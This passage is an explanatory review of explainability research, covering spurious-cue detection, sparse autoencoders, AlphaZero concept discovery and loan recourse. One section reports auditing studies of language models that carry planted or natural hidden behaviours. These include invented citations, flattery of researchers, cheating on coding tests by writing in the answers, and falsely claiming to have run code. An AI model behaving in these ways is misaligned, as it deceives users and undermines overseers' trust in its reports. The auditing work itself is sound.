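Lai and colleagues suggest selecting for abnormality by asking engineers which features the model should not base its decisions on. But engineers can name only the errors they have thought of. A lender's engineer might list age and postcode, but would probably not think of the applicant's web browser before seeing it in an explanation.

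Asking what the model *should* use and flagging everything else is safer, because it can catch a feature that nobody had thought to forbid. Shared Interest and the reversed belief prediction model both do this. Showing people the model's own reasons also leaves them less to imagine. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students reviewed the concepts that image classifiers used and marked the ones that looked spurious.

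Even so, the explanation has to show the feature in a form that people recognise, and they have to take it seriously. In interviews for *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), people saw words that a model used to detect fake hotel reviews and tried to work out why the words mattered. When they failed, they either ignored the words or made up reasons that had no basis in the model's behaviour.

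Experts may dismiss surprises too. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About half had used them to debug models, and 44.1% checked the explanations against expert knowledge. This is a reasonable check, but it can lead an engineer to reject an accurate explanation of a faulty model. If a radiologist says that a hospital's label cannot indicate arthritis, the engineer may conclude that the attribution method is broken. (Some surprising reasons also turn out to be right, so an unexpected feature is not always an error.)

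### Tests with planted cues

To test whether explanations reveal errors, researchers need models with known errors. They create such models by planting a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that planted cues show what a model relies on, which human annotations alone cannot.

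In one encouraging early demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a model recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But they already knew about the snow, and the harder test is whether someone who doesn't know about a cue will find it.

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. The attributions correctly highlighted those backgrounds.

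The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identified dog breeds. The participants saw each model's predictions and attributions, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. Depending on the attribution method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for one that relied on a spurious cue. Most participants noticed that the attributions for that second model were not where they expected, but many were still unwilling to reject it. They were much more willing to reject a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

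#### Cues the engineer does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and checked that the model switched its answer to the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time.

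When the researchers looked for a cue they knew about, attributions picked out the tag and the stripes fairly well but were much less reliable for the blur, which has no clear shape to highlight.

To imitate an engineer who did not know about the cue, the researchers generated explanations for images that did not contain it. They then measured how closely the flawed model's attributions resembled those of a sound model, on a scale where scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity. For hand X-rays and the tag cue, three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 and a fourth scored 0.75. The researchers concluded that none of the methods would reliably warn the engineer.

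The low scores leave some room for doubt, because they mean the flawed model's attributions did look different from a sound model's. But engineers seldom have a sound model for comparison, and no attribution can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. When the tag was in the image, attributions often highlighted it even for sound models that did not rely on it. Clark and colleagues found the same problem with watermarks four years later.

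The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. The table gives each group's median ratings on a scale from 1 (definitely would not recommend the model) to 5 (definitely would).

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
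|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attributions (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw attributions or concepts rated the flawed model 3, one point below the sound one. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, they hardly rejected the model. Only people who had a warning and saw concepts gave it a median below 3. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on concepts that the user supplies, so it works best when somebody has already guessed the problem. One-point differences also deserve caution, because people who had a warning but no explanation rated the flawed model higher than the sound one.

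*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposed a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this.

### Finding cues without naming them first

Researchers have since looked for patterns across many cases, so that no one has to suspect a particular cue beforehand. One technique groups images with similar attributions, and a person then inspects each group for a strange strategy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that the technique worked poorly with complex features and with datasets in which very few images lacked the usual cue. The second weakness is serious because a model is most likely to learn a cue that is nearly always present.

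Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, rank the regions of an image by importance and compare the rankings of three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute. The cue need not be visible to the engineer, but somebody still has to choose and record the attribute. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace predictions back to regions of specific training images, which exposed small planted patches that ordinary attributions had missed.

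In Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that a text classifier might use as shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a short test that a computer can run. The system keeps the patterns that are associated with a label, then edits them out of texts while preserving the meaning. If removing a pattern makes the classifier less confident in the associated label, the classifier was relying on that pattern.

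The editing step matters because a model may not use every cue in its training data. In a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but that alone doesn't show that a model trained on the data relies on "never". The system confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a similar model with the same training data. It confirmed none for sentiment classifiers. Lai and colleagues' model learned from far fewer reviews, so this result does not rule out that it relies on the word "this".

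Some of the confirmed patterns were biases that researchers had already documented. Finding them is good evidence that the method works but weaker evidence that it can find something new, because the language model's training data may have described those biases.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

With large language models, the problem is often an unwanted behaviour that appears only in certain conversations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 language models. The behaviours included inventing citations and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

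The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second language model to write many varied openings for the model under test to continue. Tools for examining the model's internal activity helped less than the best prompting tools, and some made the results worse.

These tools did produce useful clues. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. When a model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests, it found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. For a model biased against AI regulation, the same tool raised the success rate from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16. Sheshadri and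 colleagues conclude that it is hard to think of the right hypothesis among so many, even though checking one is easy.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for behaviours that no one had planted. Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model flags anything unexpected. An AI agent then edits the prompt to see which changes make the behaviour disappear. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's input names, "max" and "min", had misled the model, since the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent changed them to "a" and "b".

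The system needs no list of forbidden features, but it investigates only what the screening model flags as surprising. The researchers also tested whether three tools that read internal activity could help an AI agent predict the effect of an edit. The agent did no better with any of them than it did by reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the relevant words and the behaviour, but seldom connected them as cause and effect. An engineer who sees an odd feature in an explanation also doesn't know whether it caused the model's behaviour, but can often find out by changing the feature and running the model again.

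*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces how much an auditor has to guess. The auditor trains a small fraction of a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster. One version of Qwen, for example, sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Training 5% of its parameters brought this behaviour to 64% of the level reached by training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in the model.

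The auditor has to suspect the behaviour but does not have to know which prompts trigger it. A rough suspicion can be enough. In tests on seven of the AuditBench models, examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour distinguished each model from the original it was based on. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

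## Selecting for abnormality to find patterns new to the user

An analyst may be looking for the same feature that an engineer would treat as a possible fault. Lai and colleagues therefore suggest also using abnormality to help people discover patterns they did not know about. In their example, a sales analyst says which features are least familiar to her as predictors of sales, and the system prioritizes those features, whether or not their values are rare.

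A reason counts as a discovery only if it is new to the recipient, the model uses it, and it is true of the world. Lai and colleagues acknowledge the last condition by limiting this use to cases where the model's process is "verifiably correct", which is hard to establish for a sales forecast.

### Scoring surprise

The score for unexpected reliance, which ranked the loan features for an engineer, needs only a small change to suit an analyst:

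surprise = importance × (1 − *q*)

Importance is the average size of the feature's attributions, and *q* is the probability that the analyst already expects the feature to predict sales. A belief prediction model could estimate *q* from her answers.

Suppose she works for a chain of garden centres, and a model predicts each shop's weekly sales.

| Feature | Importance | Chance she expects it (*q*) | Surprise |
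|---|---|---|---|
| Price discounts | £900 | 0.95 | 45 |
| School holidays | £600 | 0.90 | 60 |
| Staff overtime | £500 | 0.30 | 350 |
| Rain forecast for the following weekend | £400 | 0.20 | 320 |
| Last digit of the shop's code | £250 | 0.05 | 238 |

The score correctly ranks discounts and holidays at the bottom. Of the other three features, only the rain forecast points to a useful new pattern, which is that customers who expect a wet weekend shop early. Overtime results from high sales, and managers enter it after the week has ended, so it cannot help with forecasting. The last digit of the shop's code correlates with sales in the training data only by coincidence.

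Overtime still comes first, and a more accurate *q* would not solve the problem, because importance describes the model and *q* describes the analyst. Neither indicates whether the pattern is real. The better the analyst knows her business, the more likely a feature that surprises her is a mistake.

### Telling a discovery from a fault

Different checks catch different faults. The first is whether the pattern holds in held-out data, meaning data not used to train the model. The shop codes would probably fail this test, since coincidences seldom repeat. Overtime would pass, because managers record it the same way every week.

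Held-out data can also share the peculiarities of the training data. The word "Chicago" would pass a test on more of the same hotel reviews, so reviews from another city would be a better test.

Expert review can catch the overtime problem, because someone who knows the payroll system can say when the figures arrive. But experts sometimes reject surprising patterns that are real, so their doubts are better used to decide what to test next than to decide whether a pattern is real.

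An experiment can show whether changing something changes the outcome. The company cannot change the weather, but it could email the weekend forecast to a random half of its customers and compare what the two halves spend. It needs this evidence only if it plans to send such emails, because a forecast that reliably predicts sales is enough for ordering stock.

Slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2026) recommend that economists divide the work in a similar way, using AI to help discover what to measure and how it relates to the outcome, and then using conventional methods to analyse what the AI finds.

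### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike the garden-centre model, a model that processes text often has no named features. It works on an embedding of the whole text, a list of numbers that each usually mix many concepts, so an editor would learn nothing from being told that the 212th number made a headline popular.

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that translates an embedding into a list of more meaningful features. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the input from that list. In a sparse autoencoder, the middle list can be longer than the input, but only a few of its numbers can be above zero for any one text. The reasoning is that a large collection of texts covers many concepts, while a single text contains only a few.

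One common version learns by minimizing this quantity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_M|)

Here x is the embedding, x̂ is the network's copy of it, and z₁ to z_M are the numbers in the middle list. The first term penalizes a bad copy, the second penalizes using many or large features, and λ sets the strength of the second penalty.

To see why this favours meaningful features, suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the network has learned three features. "Protest" adds (1, 0) to the copy, "money" adds (0, 1) and "economic inequality" adds (0.7, 0.7). The network could copy a headline with the embedding (1.4, 1.4) by setting protest and money to 1.4 each, or by setting inequality to 2. Both copies are perfect, but the penalty is 2.8λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so the network learns to describe the headline with one specific concept.

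The features still need names, so a language model compares texts in which a feature is strong with texts in which it is weak or absent, and describes the difference. Another model can then look for the described concept in other texts to check how well the description matches the feature.

### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes two large evaluations with poor results. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's internal numbers directly. Wu and colleagues found that four simpler methods detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and that plain instructions were better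 at making a model write about a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues argue that in all these tasks somebody had already chosen the concept. An imperfect copy of an embedding contains less information than the original, so it is poorly suited to finding a known concept. A sparse autoencoder is useful when nobody knows what to look for, because it produces a list of candidates. In one study they cite, researchers examined a language model that had just written a line of verse ending in "it". Features for rhyming words and for "rabbit" were already active, which suggested that the model had planned the end of the next line. Further experiments supported this.

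They also point out that an unreliable feature does less damage in discovery. Once a feature has led researchers to a concept, they can label the texts for that concept directly and test it without using the feature again.

The distinction is helpful, but it fits past results better than it predicts new ones. Prompting tools worked best in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, even though the investigator did not know which behaviour it was looking for. Peng and colleagues also concede that newer results with known concepts are more encouraging.

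Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the answer, which is a weaker meaning than the analyst would want. For example, everyone understands surprise, but a researcher may not know that it attracts clicks, though an experienced editor may.

### Generating hypotheses from text

Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned the technique into a method called HypotheSAEs. It works in three steps:

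1. A sparse autoencoder learns features from the embeddings of a collection of texts.
2. A regression that sets most weights to zero picks the features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks. The researchers adjust its penalty until exactly the number of features they want remains.
3. GPT-4o proposes three descriptions of each feature, based on ten texts where it is strong and ten where it is weak. A smaller model tests the descriptions on 200 more texts, and the most accurate one becomes a hypothesis.

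The researchers first tried the method on problems with known answers. They marked Wikipedia articles that belonged to any of five topics and checked whether the method could recover those topics. It found two exactly, including episodes of *The Simpsons*. Its versions of the other three were slightly too broad or too narrow, such as New York state routes instead of roads across the north-eastern United States.

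They then generated 20 hypotheses for each of three real datasets. One contained pairs of headlines for the same story from the website Upworthy, which had shown them to visitors at random. The others were restaurant reviews with star ratings and speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07. A language model labelled held-out texts for each hypothesis, and a regression tested all 20 together. Running 20 tests makes a false positive more likely, so a hypothesis counted as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

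The table compares the results with those of three other methods. NLParam has a language model label the units of a small neural network, BERTopic groups texts by topic, and HypoGeniC asks a language model to propose hypotheses from examples.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
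| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

Headlines did better if they evoked embarrassment or mentioned being shocked, and worse if they asked the reader a question or described something that helped a community. All 15 significant findings stayed significant after the researchers controlled for five hypotheses from an earlier study of the same headlines. Adding the 15 findings to those hypotheses raised predictive accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method also described the speeches more informatively than lists of phrases did. An earlier study had linked the phrase "oil companies" to Democrats, while HypotheSAEs found that Democrats *criticized* oil companies.

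These are good results for finding real patterns, but the method selects features by how well they predict and has no equivalent of *q*. Many of its findings are unsurprising, such as that food poisoning goes with low ratings or that critics of the Republican leadership tend to be Democrats. Movva and colleagues measured novelty against published research, which is a reasonable test for a scientist but a poor guide to what a restaurant owner already knows. A surprise score could rank the findings for each user.

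A pattern can also be misread even if it passes the held-out test. The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which senators use to move business along. This is probably because Republicans held the majority and managed the schedule. If so, the pattern would not reflect Republican opinions and might reverse after an election, but testing on held-out speeches from the same Congress could not reveal that. For the headlines, random assignment shows that the wording affected clicks. However, two headlines usually differ in several ways, so the best test of a single concept would be a new pair that differed only in that concept.

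Peng and colleagues describe a study that used sparse autoencoders to find what people favoured when they compared language models' responses. In some of the data, people often preferred toxic responses. This pattern is real and surprising, but it is also a fault in the data and a good reason not to train a model on those judgments.

#### What the method can miss

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds often learn different features. Held-out tests guard against false discoveries but cannot recover a concept that the autoencoder never learned, so a concept's absence is not evidence that it doesn't matter.

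Testing more features reduces the risk of missing one but increases the number of false positives. If someone tested 1,000 meaningless features at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would look significant. HypotheSAEs avoids this by choosing 20 candidates on one set of texts and testing only those on another. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead proposes generating many hypotheses and testing them with statistical methods designed for many tests at once.

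An analysis can also miss a pattern whose direction differs between groups. If a wet forecast raised sales at garden centres with a café and lowered them at those without one, an analysis of all the shops together might find no effect. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to search within conditions that the researcher chooses. The researcher has to suspect that a condition matters, but does not need to guess the pattern.

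### Teaching chess grandmasters

A more ambitious test of discovery is whether a model can teach the world's best experts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so for each position they compared the continuation it preferred with weaker ones. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, on the network's internal activity, z, and searched for the smallest and sparsest weights that satisfied:

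v · z(preferred, step *t*) ≥ v · z(weaker, step *t*), for every step *t*

The concept is therefore something that is at least as present throughout AlphaZero's plan as in the alternatives. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

This produces many candidates, and the researchers applied two filters. They first tested whether each concept was teachable by training an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking its moves in other positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next they measured novelty:

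novelty = error when rebuilding v from human games − error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games

A concept passed if rebuilding it from AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, however many components the researchers used. This test removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The novelty filter serves the same purpose as 1 − *q*, but it uses the recorded games of strong players instead of a survey. The teachability filter provides some protection against faults, because a quirk of one position would not help the weaker program in other positions.

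Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved a first set of puzzles without help, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and solved a new set based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
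| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work that would otherwise have lost.

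The study had four participants, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They accept that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, although they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions could have tested this possibility. The researchers made that comparison only for the weaker program, which learned much less from random positions than from ones that illustrated a concept.

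It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for a given concept had in common, and described their summaries as incomplete. A concept that nobody can put into words may still improve someone's play, but it would be of little use to an analyst who has to justify a decision to her manager.

Chess comes unusually close to meeting Lai and colleagues' condition that the model be verifiably correct, because AlphaZero is undoubtedly strong and anyone can play out the moves it suggests. Users of a sales model have no such assurance that its output is correct.

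Later research supports the idea that strong chess programs depart from human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) detected ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a grandmaster-level model, but with only 50–65% accuracy in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain new concepts, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to read. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to an open-source relative of AlphaZero, and its hand-picked examples concerned rook threats and the protection of pieces, which are familiar to any club player.

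### Finding what a particular user does not know

Explanations of everyday decisions can also be selected for surprise. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that leaves a birthday cake on the patio and is asked why by its owner. The robot left it there because the cake has to stay cool, it is too big for the fridge, and it is cool outside. The owner already knows that cakes with icing need to stay cool, so giving that reason would not help.

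Spillner and colleagues call the beliefs that the robot and its owner do not share their "uncommon ground", and propose that the robot should state the fact or rule most likely to lie there. To estimate this, it records how much support each belief has from past interactions with the owner:

- **Strong support:** the owner told the robot that the cake was for later.
- **Medium support:** the owner has been in the kitchen, so she presumably knows how warm it is.
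- **Weak support:** the robot once put food elsewhere when it did not fit in the fridge, and the owner did not object.
- **No support:** nothing suggests that she knows the temperature on the patio.

The robot therefore answers that it is cool outside. If the owner had known this but had never seen the robot deal with an oversized cake, the robot would have mentioned the fridge. This procedure implements Hilton's principle that an answer should fill a gap in the questioner's knowledge. It works like the surprise score without the importance term. Importance matters less here because the decision depends on every step in the chain of reasoning.

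The proposal also deals sensibly with errors. If the owner learns that the patio is cool, she may agree with the robot. If she thinks the robot is wrong, or that a patio is no place for a cake, the explanation shows her what to correct. She can check the temperature by opening the door, whereas a patient cannot check an unfamiliar medical claim so easily. Spillner and colleagues say that medical and legal explanations may need to be complete or the same for everyone.

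They have not tested the idea on users, and it assumes that the robot reasons with explicit facts and rules. If several beliefs have no support, the robot has no basis for choosing between them.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested a related approach in an experiment with 628 people. The system predicts the choice a person would probably make and explains how the AI's choice differs from it, whereas an ordinary explanation only justifies the AI's choice. People who saw the contrastive explanations improved more at making decisions on their own than people who saw ordinary ones, with no loss of accuracy.

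Like the chess study, this experiment measured what people could do without the AI, and it also had a comparison group, which the chess study lacked. It is good evidence that people can learn from explanations aimed at their likely mistakes. But such explanations depend on the AI being right when it disagrees with the user, because otherwise they could teach her the AI's error.

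## Selecting for what a person can change

People refused a loan usually want to know how to get approved next time. Lai and colleagues intend the changeability goal for them. They suggest asking applicants which features they could change, or change most easily. In their loan example, the explanation would then favour making fewer credit enquiries over a large increase in income. Other researchers have studied the same problem under the name "recourse", which means the actions a person can take to get a better decision from a model later.

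### What makes a change useful

A feature is mutable if its value can change at all, and actionable if the person can change it directly. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) give race as an example of an immutable feature and a bank balance as an actionable one. A credit score is mutable but not actionable, because it changes only when something else does, such as the person's savings. An actionable change must also take no more money, time and effort than the person can spare, and it must change the model's decision.

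The table applies these distinctions to the refused loan applicant, whose score has to fall from 1.45 to zero or below.

| Feature | Can she change it? | Cost to her | Value that would win approval by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio (45%) | Yes, by paying off debt | High | 24% |
| Income ($38,000) | Partly, if an employer agrees | High | $68,000 |
| Credit enquiries (5) | Indirectly, by not applying for credit until old enquiries expire | Low, but slow | None (zero enquiries leaves a score of 0.70) |
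| Outdated browser | Yes | A few minutes | None (updating it leaves a score of 0.95) |
| Credit history (4 years) | No, it only grows with time | A very long wait | 23 years |
| Late payments (0) | No, there are none to remove | – | None |

The browser is the easiest feature to change, but updating it is not enough to reverse the decision. Ranking features by ease alone would therefore give the applicant poor advice. A selector also has to check how much each change would affect the score.

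### The cheapest change that works

Counterfactual explanations already include that check. Wachter and colleagues wanted them to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one. Because some features are easier to change than others, they suggested giving people several different counterfactuals. But their definition does not exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

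Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the search for useful changes into an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the list of the applicant's features, a is a list of changes to them, and f is the model. A(x) is the set of changes feasible for someone with those features. For example, it can allow a person to gain a PhD but not lose one. For a linear model, a standard solver either finds the easiest feasible change or proves that none exists. The proof is valuable because merely failing to find a change doesn't show that there isn't one.

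Suppose the loan applicant can wait until her enquiries fall to zero and can reduce her debt-to-income ratio to as low as 30%. Cutting her enquiries to zero would leave her score at 0.70. Cutting her debt ratio to 34% would leave it at 0.68, and even at 30% it would be 0.40. Neither change alone would get the loan approved, although both features have large attributions (0.60 and 0.70). Together, zero enquiries and a debt ratio of 34% would bring the score to −0.07, and the lender would approve the loan. If an explanation only listed debt and enquiries as two reasons for the refusal, she might spend a year fixing one of them and still be refused.

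Other combinations also work, such as a debt ratio of 30% with two enquiries (−0.05), so the advice depends on the cost function. Ustun and colleagues measure cost by how far a person would have to move relative to other people. Under one of their functions, each step counts as harder for people already near the top, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as more than six times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th. Unless an expert adjusts the function, the same percentile change counts as equally difficult for every feature.

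Developers can also use the optimisation to check a model before anyone applies. Ustun and colleagues did this with data on 30,000 credit card holders, varying a setting that makes a model use fewer features. The setting barely affected accuracy, but at one end of its range the typical person with recourse had to move at least one feature by 39 percentiles, compared with 20 at the other end. Some people lost recourse because the model relied on whether they had *ever* defaulted. A developer could fix this by recording only recent defaults. No method of selecting reasons could have helped these people, because nothing they could change would have altered the model's decision.

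### Changes that bring others with them

The optimisation treats each feature as if it could change without affecting the others. Karimi and colleagues show that this can overstate how much a person must change to get a different decision. In their example, a bank lends to people whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the applicant's savings, which brings the total to $225,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000).

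Their method therefore searches for the easiest action instead of the easiest set of new feature values to reach. It predicts the consequences of each action using a causal model, which contains an equation for how each feature depends on the others. They tested it on 50 people classified as risky by models trained on German credit data. Actions taken directly from counterfactuals required more effort than the method's recommendations, by an average of 39% for one type of model and 65% for another. For a 32-year-old man, the counterfactual amounted to waiting six years, while the causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less.

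The loan applicant's debt ratio also depends on her income. She pays $17,100 a year towards her debts, which is 45% of her $38,000 income. If the ratio stayed at 45%, she would need to earn about $68,000 for approval. But at $51,000, the same payments would be 33.5% of her income, and the higher income and lower ratio together would bring her score just below zero.

This link is simple arithmetic, but others are harder to establish. A raise may lead one person to save more and another to take out a car loan. Karimi and colleagues assume that the causal model is correct and complete. In the German example, they estimated its equations with linear regression, so the savings they report are only as reliable as those equations.

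### Learning what a change costs a person

A causal model can predict what an action will do, but not how hard the action will be for a particular person. Lai and colleagues' idea of learning from a few human judgments is useful here, because applicants know far more about their own circumstances than a lender does.

De Toni and Viappiani (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, describe a system that learns a person's costs by asking her to choose between plans. Suppose the loan applicant sees these two:

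- Reduce the debt ratio by 11 points and wait for all five enquiries to expire.
- Reduce the debt ratio by 15 points and wait for three enquiries to expire.

Both plans would win approval. If *d* is the burden of paying off each point of debt and *e* is the burden of removing each enquiry, choosing the plan with less debt repayment implies that 11*d* + 5*e* < 15*d* + 3*e*, so *e* < 2*d*. Removing an enquiry therefore bothers her less than paying off two points of debt, and the system can pick its next question to narrow the range further. In tests on real datasets, De Toni and Viappiani's system needed only a handful of rounds to find good personal plans. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) builds an interface around the same kind of question.

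A few answers still leave some uncertainty about how difficult a person would find each change. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) accounts for the whole range of difficulties that remain plausible when it searches for a plan.

It is also possible to ask nothing and offer a choice. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, point out that only one option in a set has to suit the person. They sample many plausible cost functions and look for the set with the lowest expected minimum cost:

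expected minimum cost = average, over the sampled cost functions, of the cost of the cheapest option in the set

Offering varied plans, such as one that relies on paying off debt and another that relies on waiting, will suit more people than offering two that both rely on debt. Choosing from a set is less work for the applicant than answering a series of questions, but she has to read several plans instead of one.

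### Responsiveness scores

Lenders often send refused applicants a list of features instead of a plan. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, report that many companies fill this list with the features that have the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They argue that this can give people "reasons without recourse", and propose selecting features by a different number:

responsiveness = reachable values of the feature that win approval / all its reachable values

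In one example, a model rejects a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get her approved, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because she cannot change it.

For the applicant with the outdated browser, debt scores 0 if her ratio cannot fall below 30%. If it could fall to 20%, she could reach any of the 25 whole percentages from 20% to 44%. The lender would approve her at five of them, so the score would be 0.20. The attribution is 0.70 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how far she can lower her ratio.

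Enquiries and the browser also score 0. When every feature scores 0, either no change will work or the person has to change several features at once. If a combination would work, Cheon and colleagues suggest warning the person that a single change will not be enough. If no combination would work, they suggest withholding the explanation and notifying developers or regulators, although a lender with a legal duty to give reasons would still have to give them.

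They tested the scores on three lending datasets. In one, a simple linear model refused 56.1% of people. Of those, 41.0% could have won approval by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change at least two, and 22.2% had no way to win approval. The researchers then listed each refused person's four highest-scoring features. No feature on the list could have won approval if changed alone in 77.3% of the lists made with SHAP and 92.7% of those made with LIME.

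These failure rates overstate how badly the methods did, because 59.0% of the people had no such feature to find. SHAP still found one for only 22.7% of people, although 41.0% had one. Excluding features that nobody can change raised this to 29.7%. Every feature on the responsiveness-based lists worked, but this was guaranteed, because the method selects only features that work and gives no list to people who have none.

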